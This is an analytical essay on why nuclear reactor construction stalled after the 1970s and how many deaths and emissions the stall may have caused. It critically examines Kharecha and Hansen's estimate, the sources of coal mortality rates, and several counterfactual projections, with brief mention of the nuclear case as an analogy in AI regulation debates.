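# The stall of nuclear power as a case of costly excess caution, and its limits as a comparison for AI

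## How nuclear power grew and then stalled

Nuclear power makes electricity from the heat of nuclear fission. Inside a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which releases heat and more neutrons that split other atoms. In most designs, water cools the reactor and the heat makes steam, which turns a turbine and a generator, much as in a coal plant. Nothing burns, so a running reactor puts no soot, sulphur dioxide or carbon dioxide into the air. Even counting emissions from mining the uranium and building the plant, coal emits more than a hundred times as much greenhouse gas as nuclear power for the same electricity, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020). The harmful products of fission stay in the used fuel, which operators have to keep isolated for a very long time. If a reactor loses its cooling, the fuel can melt and some of that material can escape.

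In June 1954, a reactor at Obninsk in the Soviet Union became the first to supply a public grid. Its capacity was 5 megawatts, about a two-hundredth of a large reactor today. Commercial-scale building took off in the mid-1960s, and from then until the early 1980s construction began on about 19 reactors a year, according to Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023*. Construction starts peaked in 1976. BMK's *No Signs of a Nuclear Renaissance*, a plainly anti-nuclear factsheet from an Austrian ministry, gives 44 for that year, while Statista's *Number of nuclear reactor construction starts worldwide from 1954 to 2023* (2024), which reproduces data from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives 42.

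Reactors take years to build, so the peak in new capacity came later. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, puts it at 40 gigawatts in 1985, with an average of 30 a year from 1984 to 1986 (a gigawatt is roughly the capacity of one large reactor). Construction then declined, and through the 1990s and early 2000s builders worldwide started only a few reactors a year. Starts have partly recovered since, to eleven in 2025, nine of them in China. Only 2009 and 2010 had more in the past 40 years (World Nuclear Association, *Global highlights for 2025*, 2026), but eleven is still a quarter of the number started in 1976.

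Construction stalled, but nuclear generation kept rising until 2006, though more slowly than before. It rose partly because operators got more out of existing reactors. The average reactor's output as a share of its maximum increased in every decade, most of all in the 1980s and 1990s. Generation then slipped, dropped sharply in 2011 and 2012, and has climbed since. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from the energy think tank Ember, gives a record 2,812 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) for 2025, only 3% more than in 2010. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's own body, gives 2,702 TWh, and the International Energy Agency gives 2,850, as ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power generation set record in 2025, IEA says* (2026) reports. The figures probably differ because some count electricity at the generator and others count it after subtracting what the plant itself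 uses.

Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has clearly shrunk. It reached 17.5% in 1996, and Ember puts it at 8.9% in 2025, the lowest since the early 1980s, when coal supplied 33%. The industry and its critics agree on this decline, and the World Nuclear Association also has the share falling from around 17% in the mid-1990s to 9%. Lang, who regards the stall as a costly mistake, cites an early projection that nuclear power would supply 14% to 21% of the world's primary energy by 2000. Primary energy includes fuel for vehicles and heating as well as electricity. Nuclear power supplied just over 4% of it in 2019, according to Our World in Data.

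Nuclear power has also shifted from one set of countries to another, which world totals don't show. Over two decades the world started up 104 reactors and closed 101, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). China accounts for 51 of the startups and none of the closures, so the rest of the world started 53 and closed 101. In what is now the European Union, the number of working reactors fell from 136 in 1989 to 100 in 2024, by BMK's count. In the United States, new orders dried up in the years after 1979, and the last two reactors to enter service, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, were seven years late and more than $16 billion over their estimate, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance*. Germany closed its last reactor in 2023 and Taiwan in 2025. France kept its reactors and still gets 69% of its electricity from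 them. Chinese and Russian designs make up 94% of the reactors begun worldwide in the past decade, according to IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

In 1979 one reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no detectable effects on the health of workers or the public. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, melted down and exploded, killing 30 people at once or soon afterwards. Researchers still dispute the toll from later cancers. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Japan then shut down its reactors and has since restarted 14 of the 33 that could run.

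Construction starts on reactors peaked three years before Three Mile Island, so none of the three accidents could have triggered the decline, though each may have deepened it. According to Rhodium Group, American construction began to falter in the mid-1970s, as growth in electricity demand slowed and questions arose about reactor safety and waste.

### Terms for counting the cost

Most claims about the harm done by the stall rest on *deaths per terawatt-hour*, which is the number of deaths that researchers attribute to a source of electricity, from accidents and pollution, divided by the electricity it made. Without the division, coal would look worse than nuclear power simply because there is more of it. Our World in Data illustrates the measure with an imaginary European town of 150,000 people, which uses about one terawatt-hour a year. If the town ran entirely on coal, at least 25 people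 would die early each year, nearly all from air pollution. With gas, 3 would. With nuclear power, one person would die every 33 years, a figure that includes the estimated deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. With wind it would be one every 25 years, and with solar one every 50, but the uncertainties are too wide to rank nuclear, wind and solar against each other.

The coal and gas death rates come from European plants with strict pollution controls, and the true world averages are probably higher. Lang uses 60 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, more than double the European figure. For any technology whose worst accidents are rare and large, the average also depends heavily on whether one occurred during the period measured. Hydropower's rate since 1965 is 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour, but almost all of it comes from one dam failure in China in 1975, and without that event the rate would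 be 0.04.

A *counterfactual* is an account of what would have happened if one thing had been different, in this case if nuclear construction had not stalled. Because nobody can observe this, a researcher estimating how many deaths the stall caused has to assume how many more reactors there would have been and what they would have replaced. The second assumption can matter more than anything else in the calculation. On the European figures above, a terawatt-hour of nuclear power saves about eight times as many lives if it replaces coal as it does if it replaces gas. The extra nuclear power might also have replaced nothing, if cheap electricity had led people to use more. Lang assumes that people would have used the same amount of electricity, and that every additional unit of nuclear electricity would have replaced coal or gas.

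Arguments about why construction stopped focus mostly on *overnight construction cost*, the cost of building a plant per kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest during construction, as if the plant were built overnight. Economists like this measure because interest rates vary between countries and decades, which would make comparisons harder. The *learning rate* is the percentage by which this cost falls each time cumulative capacity doubles, and it is negative if the cost rises. But overnight cost leaves out much of the expense of delay. A company that borrows billions pays interest for as long as the plant is unfinished, and construction times vary widely. Two of the reactors that joined the grid in 2025 took 62 months (in China) and 163 months (in India) to build, according to the World Nuclear Association. If new rules or lawsuits slow a project, overnight cost includes the expense of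 crews waiting or redoing work, but not the added interest.

The *linear no-threshold model* comes up wherever people argue about whether radiation protection rules were too strict. It assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe level. If some dose gives one person in 100 a fatal cancer, the model predicts that a thousandth of that dose gives one person in 100,000 a fatal cancer. If ten million people each receive the smaller dose, the model predicts 100 deaths. No study could detect those deaths among the millions from ordinary cancer, so the model is very hard to confirm or refute at low doses. Much of the disagreement over Chernobyl's death toll is about whether to apply the model to very small doses across very large populations.

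*ALARA* is the rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. It follows fairly naturally from the linear model, because if no dose is harmless, every reduction does some good. How strict the rule is depends on what a regulator takes "reasonably" to mean. A regulator who applies it plant by plant also has no particular reason to consider the coal that a utility will burn if the reactor becomes too expensive to build.

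### Two errors, and three claims inside "excess caution"

A society that has to decide about a new technology before it knows the danger can make two mistakes. *Premature acceptance* means treating an unsafe technology as safe. *Belated acceptance* means refusing or delaying a technology that is safe enough. Without new evidence about the risk, avoiding one mistake tends to make the other more likely. Better evidence can make both less likely.

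The victims of premature acceptance are easier to see than the victims of excess caution. A reactor accident has a date and a place, and an inquiry usually follows. People who die early because a coal plant ran where a reactor might have been built have ordinary heart and lung disease, and no doctor could tell them apart from other patients. So one would expect officials to hear more about premature acceptance and to guard against it more.

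Reactor designs differed in safety, though, so nuclear power can't be judged safe or unsafe as a whole. The Soviet Union was too quick to accept the design used at Chernobyl, whose power could surge out of control at low output. A country that rejected a sound design in the same years and burned coal instead made the opposite error.

People who speak of excess caution usually mean belated acceptance, which is why nuclear power comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. Some people fear that the world will withhold an AI system that is in fact safe and lose the good it would have done, and they cite nuclear power as a warning. That argument, like the use of the nuclear case against regulators in general, depends on three separate claims: that caution caused the stall, that the stall led to deaths, and that the caution did more harm than good.

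The claim that caution caused the stall is contested, because slower growth in demand and cheap gas also worked against new reactors. Rhodium Group describes the stricter licensing that followed the accidents as one of many factors in the rising cost of American plants. Caution also comes in several kinds. A regulator may demand another safety system, the public may protest, as about 200,000 people did against the Lemóniz plant near Bilbao in 1977, or a government may decide for political reasons to close working reactors, as happened with four of the seven that shut in 2025. We can learn little about one kind from evidence about another.

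The stall could have led to deaths whatever caused it. If utilities stopped ordering reactors only because they had overestimated demand, and burned coal to meet the actual demand, people still died from the smoke. Lang, whose estimate of the deaths is among the largest, states that his paper does not explore the causes of the stall. So even a good estimate of deaths from the stall does not show how many were due to caution. If caution accounts for a third of the missing reactors, then roughly a third of the deaths would be due to it.

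Even someone who grants both of those points may deny that the caution did more harm than good. The rules that made reactors more expensive may also have made them safer, and in the West, at least, nuclear power's low death rate comes from plants that operated under those rules. Weighing the harm against the benefit requires knowing how many accidents the rules prevented, which analysts can only estimate from models of how reactors fail and a record of only a handful of meltdowns.

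## Deaths avoided by the reactors that were built

Any estimate of what the unbuilt reactors would have done starts with what the existing ones did. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, climate scientists at NASA's Goddard Institute and Columbia University, published a widely cited estimate in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013). They calculated that between 1971 and 2009 nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution and greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They assumed that without reactors, coal and gas plants would have generated the same electricity. Kharecha and Hansen have written that the backlash against nuclear power motivated the paper, so they weren't neutral, but their method is simple enough for anyone to check.

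### How the calculation works

They began with the electricity each country's reactors generated each year. Their other figures imply a world total of about 66,000 TWh, which today's reactors would take more than 23 years to generate.

Kharecha and Hansen then decided what would have replaced each reactor based on its *capacity factor*, which is a plant's actual output as a share of what it would make if it ran at full power all the time. Of the 441 reactors the IAEA listed in 2011, they assumed that coal would have replaced those with a capacity factor above 65% and gas would have replaced the rest. They based the cut-off on typical values for coal and gas plants. Weighting the reactors by the power they produced gave each country a fixed split between coal and gas, which they applied to every year back to 1971. The worldwide split is about 95% coal and 5% gas.

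The last step is multiplication. They used 28.67 deaths per TWh for coal, 2.82 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear power, so for each country and year:

deaths avoided = nuclear output × (coal share × 28.67 + gas share × 2.82 − 0.074)

With the world split, the bracketed term is about 27.3 deaths per TWh, so 66,000 TWh gives 1.8 million deaths avoided. This is close to the published total of 1.84 million, which is a sum of country-by-country figures. Deaths avoided averaged 76,000 a year in 2000–2009. Germany accounts for about 117,000 over the whole period.

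Kharecha and Hansen attribute 4,900 deaths to nuclear power, about 370 times fewer than the 1.84 million they estimate it prevented. They also estimated this figure rather than counting deaths, multiplying output by a rate of 0.074 deaths per terawatt-hour. By this method, 1,500 of the deaths fall in the United States and only 460 in the former Soviet Union, where Chernobyl happened. Kharecha and Hansen suspect that 4,900 is far too high, while others think Chernobyl alone killed many more. An additional 60,000 deaths, the top of the range that Our World in Data reports from studies of Chernobyl published in the early 2000s, would reduce the 1.84 million by only about 3%.

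### What one reactor saves

The same arithmetic works for a single plant. A 1-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the year makes 7.9 TWh (1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours × 0.9). It prevents about 226 deaths a year if it replaces average European coal power, about 607 if it replaces Chinese coal power, for which Kharecha and Hansen list 77 deaths per TWh, and about 22 if it replaces gas. The reactor itself causes about 0.6 deaths a year.

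These estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence range for the European coal rate runs from 7.15 to 114 deaths per TWh, a factor of four in each direction from the central estimate, so the 226 could be anywhere from 56 to 900. Applying the same factor to the world total gives a range of roughly 460,000 to 7.3 million.

Kharecha and Hansen's paper also leaves out illness. They note that coal and gas cause about ten serious illnesses, such as heart failure and chronic bronchitis, for every death, compared with about three for nuclear power. The paper leaves out deaths from climate change too, and both omissions make the benefit look smaller than it was.

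### Where the death rates come from

All of the death rates come from *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007), a review in the medical journal *The Lancet*. It compares fuels over the whole fuel cycle, from mining to waste disposal, using methods from a European research programme called ExternE. In outline, ExternE researchers took particular power plants, modelled where the wind carried the emissions, estimated how many people breathed them, and applied the increase in death rates that epidemiologists had found for that level of pollution. The deaths are therefore estimates, not individual counts. According to Our World in Data, between 88% and 99% of them result from years of exposure rather than a few days of bad air.

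Sauvons le Climat (2023), a French campaign group, reproduces the figures behind the 28.67. Hard coal causes 24.5 deaths per TWh from pollution and 0.12 from accidents. Lignite, a softer and dirtier coal, causes 32.6 and 0.12. The 28.67 is the simple average of the two totals, regardless of which coal a country burns, so it is about 16% too high for a country that burns only hard coal.

The group also prints a different set of European figures, in *life-years*. A life-year is one year of life lost by one person, so this measure, unlike a count of deaths, accounts for how early people die. Coal causes the loss of 122 life-years per TWh, gas 32 and nuclear power 9. Coal is therefore about 14 times as harmful as nuclear power by this measure, but nearly 400 times as harmful by deaths. The two sets can't both be right about nuclear power, because 0.074 deaths could not add up to 9 lost years.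 The difference matters less than it seems when a reactor replaces coal, because even by the life-year figures the reactor would prevent 93% of the loss. A reactor that replaces gas would prevent only 72%.

Nuc Eng's *The Risk of Coal Production*, a page on a nuclear engineering reference site, calls the coal death rate "unbelievably high" and traces it to ExternE's assumption that fine particles have no safe level. Kharecha and Hansen could look inconsistent for using this rate, since they doubt the similar linear no-threshold model for radiation at low doses. But the evidence of harm at low levels is better for particles. *The impact of PM2.5 on mortality in older adults* reports links between particles and deaths at the concentrations that ordinary people breathe, including levels below the American standard of the time.

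Others think it is too low for the world as a whole, partly because pollution controls are weaker outside Europe. Plants in many countries also stand closer to cities, and newer research finds that air pollution does more harm than researchers thought in 2007. As a rough check, Our World in Data multiplied the European death rates for coal, oil and gas by the world's output from each in 2021, which gives 280,000 deaths a year. Recent studies put annual deaths from all fossil fuel pollution at 3.6 million or even 8.7 million, and the site calculates that power plants cause between 1.1 and 2.55 million of them. That is four to nine times the number based on European rates, and would put coal at 93 to 224 deaths per TWh.

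That check is crude, because it scales up coal, oil and gas by the same factor, and estimates of the totals it uses vary widely. *Health impact assessment of PM2.5 from uncovered coal trains* cites another estimate of about five million. But other figures are also well above the European one. *Mortality rates (deaths per TWh) from energy sources* (2015), a table in a nuclear science journal, gives 100 deaths per TWh for coal worldwide, 160 in China and 15 in the United States. Lang's rate of 60 is lower than most of the worldwide figures.

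### What newer research on coal finds

*Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman, Choirat and colleagues, 2023) is the largest recent study of coal deaths and covers 480 coal-burning units. Coal smoke contains sulphur dioxide, which forms fine particles in the air that people breathe deep into their lungs. The team modelled how the wind carried sulphur dioxide from each unit in each year from 1999 to 2020, and estimated how much particle pollution each unit added in every ZIP code. They then compared these estimates with deaths among people on Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over, in records covering 650 million person-years.

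Each extra microgram of coal particles per cubic metre of air was associated with an increase of about 1.25% in the death rate, 2.1 times the increase that earlier researchers had found for fine particles from all sources. Henneman and colleagues attribute 460,000 deaths to coal over the 22 years. With the older estimates for particles in general, they would have attributed 200,000 to 240,000 deaths to the same exposure. Studies that treat coal particles like any others, as most have done, may therefore miss about half of the deaths from coal.

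Studies like this can overstate the harm from pollution, because richer people, who tend to be healthier anyway, can move to cleaner areas. Henneman and colleagues therefore also looked at changes within each ZIP code over time, and found that death rates fell most where coal pollution fell most. Their result also depends on the pollution model. For 2006, a more detailed model of atmospheric chemistry gave 20,000 deaths, compared with 35,000 from theirs. Adjusting their exposure figures to match measured sulphate particles raised the 22-year total from 460,000 to 790,000. The 460,000 estimate is therefore less precise than its confidence interval, which is within 10% either way, suggests.

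Henneman and colleagues attribute more than 43,000 deaths a year to coal between 1999 and 2007, when American coal plants generated close to 2,000 TWh a year. From these figures we calculate a rate of about 22 deaths per TWh, which includes only people over 65 and only pollution associated with sulphur dioxide. This is a little under the European figure of 28.67, but the rate for all ages could easily be higher than that. The rate that Kharecha and Hansen used therefore looks about right for rich countries at the start of this century.

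### Why scrubbers and fuel switching change the answer

It does not look right for American coal plants today. In the same study, the deaths attributed to them fell from over 43,000 a year to 1,600 in 2020, partly because plants burned less coal and partly because they burned it more cleanly. Scrubbers remove sulphur dioxide from a plant's exhaust gas, usually by spraying it with a mixture of water and limestone. After operators installed them at the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania in 2009 and 2010, attributable deaths dropped from 640 a year to 80. Other plants switched to coal with less sulphur. Many closed as regulators tightened the limits and gas got cheaper. *Exploring Regional Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Exposure Reduction Pathways* estimates that the damage done by American utilities fell by almost half between 2008 and 2014 alone.

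Rasel, Cohan and colleagues (2026), in *Emissions Reductions at Coal Power Plants Continue to Offer Routes*, estimated that closing 94 of the remaining American coal facilities would prevent about 1,170 deaths a year among people aged 65 and over. Those facilities emit 485 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, and coal power emits about a tonne per megawatt-hour, so they must generate between 420 and 490 TWh a year. That implies roughly 2.5 deaths per TWh, about the same as Markandya and Wilkinson's figure for European gas. The true figure is probably higher, since Rasel and colleagues leave out everyone under 65 and regard their estimate as conservative.

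Kharecha and Hansen use the same death rate for every year from 1971 to 2009. The rate is probably too low for the 1970s, when few plants had scrubbers. It may also be too low for China throughout the period, and too high for the cleanest plants of the 2000s. These errors partly cancel out, but nobody has shown that they cancel exactly.

In the 1990s the United States capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and let companies trade permits to emit it. While the cap was tight enough to limit emissions, a reactor that replaced a coal plant freed permits that another coal plant could use, so it prevented less pollution than the formula implies. Without nuclear power, the extra coal smoke might also have led governments to require scrubbers sooner.

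The table applies the different rates to the 1-gigawatt reactor from the earlier example.

| What the reactor replaces | Deaths per TWh | Deaths avoided a year |
|---|---|---|
| US coal in 2023, people 65 and over only (worked out from Rasel and colleagues) | about 2.5 | about 20 |
| European gas (Markandya and Wilkinson) | 2.82 | 22 |
| US coal (2015 journal table) | 15 | 118 |
| US coal in 1999–2007, people 65 and over only (worked out from Henneman and colleagues) | about 22 | about 170 |
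| European coal and lignite (Markandya and Wilkinson) | 28.67 | 226 |
| Chinese coal (Kharecha and Hansen) | 77 | 607 |
| Coal worldwide (Our World in Data, rough) | 93–224 | 730–1,770 |
| Chinese coal (2015 journal table) | 160 | 1,260 |

The carbon estimate depends much less on what would have replaced the reactors. Scrubbers don't remove carbon dioxide, and for the same electricity, gas emits more than half as much greenhouse gas as coal (602 tonnes per gigawatt-hour against 1,045) but causes only a tenth of the deaths. If gas had replaced every reactor, the estimate of emissions avoided would fall from 64 billion tonnes to about 36 billion, and the estimate of deaths avoided would fall from 1.84 million to about 180,000. The 64 billion tonnes equal about 8% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in those years.

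### Would coal really have replaced the reactors?

The total depends mostly on the 95% share for coal, because gas would have killed far fewer people. With an even split between coal and gas, the total would be about a million. The 65% rule is an odd way to choose between the two, since it depends on how much of the time a reactor ran and ignores which fuels the country had. It also leaves out oil, which supplied much of the electricity in several countries before the 1973 price shock. Oil causes 18.4 deaths per TWh in the European figures, between coal and gas.

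Apart from the rule, Kharecha and Hansen point out that utilities built most reactors before 1990, while the efficient gas turbines that could have done the same job arrived only in the early 1990s. Coal was cheap and plentiful, and coal plants resembled nuclear plants in size, cost and operating hours. Power plants also last for decades, so a coal plant that opened in 1980 would probably still have been running in 2009. This argument is convincing for most of the period. Coal's exact share of the replacement power is a guess, but well above half seems right.

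They also assume that every unit of nuclear electricity replaced a full unit from coal or gas, which may not be true on real grids. Millstein et al. (2024), in *Climate and air quality benefits of wind and solar generation*, found that in 2019–2022 each megawatt-hour of American wind power displaced about 0.89 megawatt-hours from fossil fuels, and each megawatt-hour of solar about 0.75. Reactors run day and night, so those ratios don't carry over directly. If 0.89 did apply, the total would fall to about 1.6 million, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the death rates.

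Kharecha and Hansen also estimated how many deaths nuclear power would prevent from 2010 to 2050, using the IAEA's low and high projections of nuclear output. It would prevent 4.39 to 7.04 million deaths if coal would otherwise supply all of that output, and 420,000 to 680,000 if gas would. They call these results upper limits, since wind or solar power could replace some of the reactors and cause about as few deaths.

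### The published objections

The journal printed two critical comments later in 2013, each with a reply. Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues (2013), in *Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”*, granted that nuclear power can cut emissions. But they argued that it can do less in the near term than energy efficiency and renewable energy, that it saves lives only at high cost and with a greater risk of spreading nuclear weapons, that it is unsuitable for bringing electricity to poor countries, and that the original paper's estimates of cancer from radiation are flawed.

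Most of this concerns what to build next and doesn't change the estimate of deaths already avoided. For example, Sovacool and colleagues cite an early study in which a dollar spent on efficiency displaced nearly seven times as much carbon dioxide as a dollar spent on reactors. That may be a good reason to spend the next dollar on insulation, but it would lower the estimate of 1.84 million deaths avoided only if the utilities that built reactors would otherwise have paid for insulation. In the 1970s and 1980s, they would more likely have built coal plants.

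When Sovacool and colleagues do address lives already saved, they suggest that if wind energy is 96 times as effective as nuclear power at cutting emissions, it may have saved 96 times as many lives, which would be about 177 million in 39 years. This argument is wrong because all renewable sources other than hydropower made about 2% of the world's electricity in the last decade of that period, against 15% for nuclear power.

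Kharecha and Hansen replied in *Response to Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”*. They objected most strongly to a table that relied on earlier work by Mark Jacobson, one of the comment's co-authors. Jacobson had assumed that a reactor takes 10 to 19 years from planning to operation, and attributed to nuclear power the emissions of the fossil fuel plants that run in the meantime. He had also added emissions from cities burning in a hypothetical nuclear war. Kharecha and Hansen dismissed the war estimate as speculation and disputed the long delays by citing France, where nuclear output rose about fifteenfold between 1977 and 1987. France shows that a country can build quickly, but delays at recent projects such as Vogtle make Jacobson's range look realistic for new reactors in Western countries, whether or not the emissions should be attributed to nuclear power.

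Kharecha and Hansen's other main argument was that wind and solar power vary with the weather and so can't replace coal plants that run around the clock. That point was stronger in 2013 than it is now that batteries are much cheaper, and it doesn't apply to the years before 2009, when little wind or solar power was available. On radiation, they replied that their figure for nuclear deaths already uses the linear no-threshold model, which they had been accused of ignoring. They also denied picking the worst estimates for coal, saying in the abstract of their reply that they had given averages with ranges.

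In the second comment, Xavier Rabilloud argued that a fixed death rate for nuclear power can't capture harm that changes over time, and that the rate was too low. In *Response to Comment by Rabilloud on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”*, Kharecha and Hansen conceded that the rate is fixed and approximate. They answered that coal's rate is almost 400 times as high and that coal makes up 95% of the power assumed to replace nuclear, so even a large error in the nuclear rate would change the result little. That is correct, but the coal rate is also fixed, and the result depends mostly on it.

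### What the figure leaves out

The estimate of 1.84 million deaths avoided covers only electricity that reactors generated. It leaves out cancelled reactors and countries that never built any, so it does not show how many more deaths would have been avoided without the stall. The study's totals are worldwide, but Scientific American repeated them in a passage about American reactors. The American share would be around 550,000 deaths avoided if coal had replaced those reactors in the same proportion as elsewhere.

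The number of deaths the stall caused depends on when and where the missing reactors would have run, so multiplying their output by 27 deaths per TWh doesn't give a reliable total. Most of them would have opened in the 1980s or later. An American reactor in place of a coal plant would have saved about 170 lives a year among people over 65 in the early 2000s, and about 20 a year now. A reactor in China might have saved 600 a year or more.

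## Projections of the reactors that were never built

Kharecha and Hansen started from metered electricity. The output of reactors that were never built can only be projected, and four projections give very different totals.

Lang, a research associate at the Australian National University, projected earlier building rates forward to 2015. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared how fast countries added reactors before and after Chernobyl. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, estimated how the American fleet would have grown without the Three Mile Island accident. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that argues for more nuclear power, based its estimate on nuclear power's share of electricity. In the table, Gt means a billion tonnes.

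| Estimate | Method | Period | Region | Deaths or life-years lost | CO2 not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang, Linear | Adds 30 gigawatts (GW) a year | 1985–2015 | World | 4.2 million deaths | 69 Gt |
| Lang, Accelerating | Extends a curve fitted to 1960–76 | 1976–2015 | World | 9.5 million deaths | 174 Gt |
| Makarin and colleagues | Compares growth before and after Chernobyl | 38 years from 1986 | World, mostly democracies | 318 million life-years | No estimate |
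| Poberejsky and Gex, more reactors | Compares the US with a weighted average of other countries | 1979–2020 | United States | 1.23 million deaths | 30.7 Gt |
| Poberejsky and Gex, more and larger reactors | Also projects reactor size from patents | 1979–2020 | United States | 2.26 million deaths | 56.5 Gt |
| Tony Blair Institute | Raises nuclear power's share of electricity | 1991–2023 | World | No estimate | 28.9 Gt |

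Makarin and colleagues mark their draft as preliminary. Lang also published the estimate in a journal article, *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone*, and answers some of the objections below in its endnotes.

### How many reactors are missing

In his Linear case, Lang starts with the 253 GW of reactors running in 1985, adds 30 GW a year until 2015, and subtracts the reactors that really closed. This gives 1,096 GW in 2015, when the world actually had 383. He assumes that the extra reactors would have run as much of the time as the real ones. Over the whole period they would have made 69,315 TWh, slightly more than all the world's reactors made between 1971 and 2009. The last step is short:

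69,315 TWh × 60 deaths per TWh = 4.16 million deaths

The text of his working paper gives 4.5 million in one place, but that looks like a slip, since the table and the conclusion both give 4.2 million.

Lang's 30 GW is the average for 1984 to 1986, when more capacity opened than at any time before or since, and he assumes that this peak would have lasted for thirty years. By Poberejsky and Gex's count, an average reactor takes nearly seven and a half years from the start of construction to commercial operation, so the reactors that opened in those years mostly date from the building boom of the 1970s. Some slowdown was likely in any case, because France, which built many of them, got 75% of its electricity from nuclear power by 1989 and had little left to replace.

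The Accelerating case assumes much faster growth. Lang fitted a quadratic curve to the cumulative capacity of reactors on which construction had begun, using data from 1960 to 1976, and extended it to 2015. On this curve, annual construction starts rise by about 2 GW each year, from about 29 GW in 1976 to 106 GW in 2015, which is around a hundred large reactors. Builders actually began eleven in 2025. On this path, nuclear capacity reaches 2,366 GW by 2015, and reactors make 66% of the world's electricity.

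Lang defends this by pointing to France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, and to forecasts from the time. In 1977, an international workshop on energy projected 913 to 1,722 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000, and his curve gives 1,152. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the forecasters could see the same boom he fitted his curve to. They also warned that long delays could hold nuclear power at the level they expected for 1985, which is closer to what happened.

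The fitted trend also ends in the year construction starts peaked, which makes the extrapolation steep. Percentage growth had been slowing for much longer. According to the Tony Blair Institute, nuclear power grew by 30% to 40% a year in the 1960s, 20% to 25% in the 1970s and 10% to 15% in the 1980s before Chernobyl. Growth in most new technologies slows like this as they get bigger, so a forecaster looking at growth rates in 1985 would probably have expected further slowing, though perhaps not to the 1% or 2% that followed.

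Makarin and colleagues estimate the number of missing reactors without choosing a curve. For the 34 countries in their data that have built reactors, they measured how many each added per year, net of closures. After Chernobyl the average country added 0.301 fewer a year, and 0.301 × 34 countries × 38 years gives 389 missing reactors. This estimate is imprecise, since the standard error on the 0.301 implies a 95% range of about 70 to 710. When they control for national income, the drop more than doubles to 0.683, which would mean about 880.

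A bigger problem is that their regression attributes the whole change after 1986 to Chernobyl. A reactor that opened in 1988 had usually been under construction since about 1980, so the lack of openings in the late 1980s mostly reflects decisions made before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex show this for the United States, where the regulator issued about 11 construction permits a year from the mid-1960s through the 1970s and then none from 1980 until 2012. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeats the claim that Chernobyl ended reactor construction in the United States, but by 1986 American companies were only finishing projects they had already started.

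Chernobyl could still have slowed or stopped reactors that were half built. An earlier version of the Makarin paper, listed among Qian's work in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023), attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Such delays could plausibly have affected openings soon after the accident, but they can't explain why companies had stopped ordering reactors. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the accident as one of several factors.

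Makarin and colleagues attribute 173 missing American reactors to Chernobyl, while Poberejsky and Gex attribute about 190 to Three Mile Island. These are largely the same reactors, so the two estimates can't both be right.

Poberejsky and Gex use a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of other countries that serves as a comparison. They choose the weights so that the average tracks the real country before some event, and treat the gap that opens afterwards as the effect of the event. Their synthetic United States has 284 reactors in 2020, when the real one had 96.

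The synthetic country matches the real one poorly before the accident. In 1970 the real country had 78 reactors in the study's data and the synthetic one had 49. By 1980 they were nearly level, at 119 and 116, but only because the synthetic country had added 67 reactors since 1970 while the real one added 41. Since the synthetic country was already adding reactors faster before the accident, some of the later gap would probably have opened anyway. It also gains 70 reactors between 2000 and 2010, although builders worldwide started only a few a year for most of that decade.

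The comparison also leaves out countries such as Belgium, Spain and Sweden that stopped building at around the same time, because the accident might have affected them too. That is a fair reason, but if those countries stopped because of high costs or slow growth in demand, they would have shown what happens without an accident at home. Leaving them out means comparing only with countries that kept building, which will make any stall look abnormal.

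The Tony Blair Institute's projection divides the world into three groups. In countries that already had reactors or could easily have built them, nuclear power's share of electricity keeps rising by 2.75% a year, as it did from 1986 to 1991, until it reaches 33%, compared with an actual 16.6% in 2023. In countries such as China, India and Brazil, the share grows by 15% a year from 1996 and reaches 11%. Poorer countries build nothing extra. The first group accounts for 24.2 Gt of the lost carbon savings and the second for 4.7 Gt.

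This method is more careful than extending a curve, because the ceiling stops growth at a level that several countries have exceeded. The 2.75% is still generous, since many of the reactors that opened from 1986 to 1991 date from the 1970s boom. The Institute estimates 2.1 Gt of avoidable emissions for 2023, which corresponds to between 2,000 and 3,500 TWh, depending on whether the reactors would have replaced coal or gas. Lang's Linear case projects an extra 4,550 TWh in 2015.

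The paper's figures for single countries are less reliable. It estimates that the United States would have avoided only 135 million tonnes of emissions in 2023 if reactors had made 40% of its electricity. Raising the nuclear share from 18% to 40% of about 4,000 TWh would add almost 900 TWh of nuclear electricity a year, and gas plants would emit about 530 million tonnes to generate that much. The paper's total for Japan since 2011, 143 million tonnes, also looks like the saving for a single year.

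### Cheaper and larger reactors

In Lang's Accelerating case, utilities would have kept ordering more reactors every year because reactors would have become very cheap. Using construction costs that other researchers had collected for seven countries, he found that the cost per kilowatt fell by 23% in the early American programme, and by 34% in the French one, with each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity. He assumed that these learning rates would have continued.

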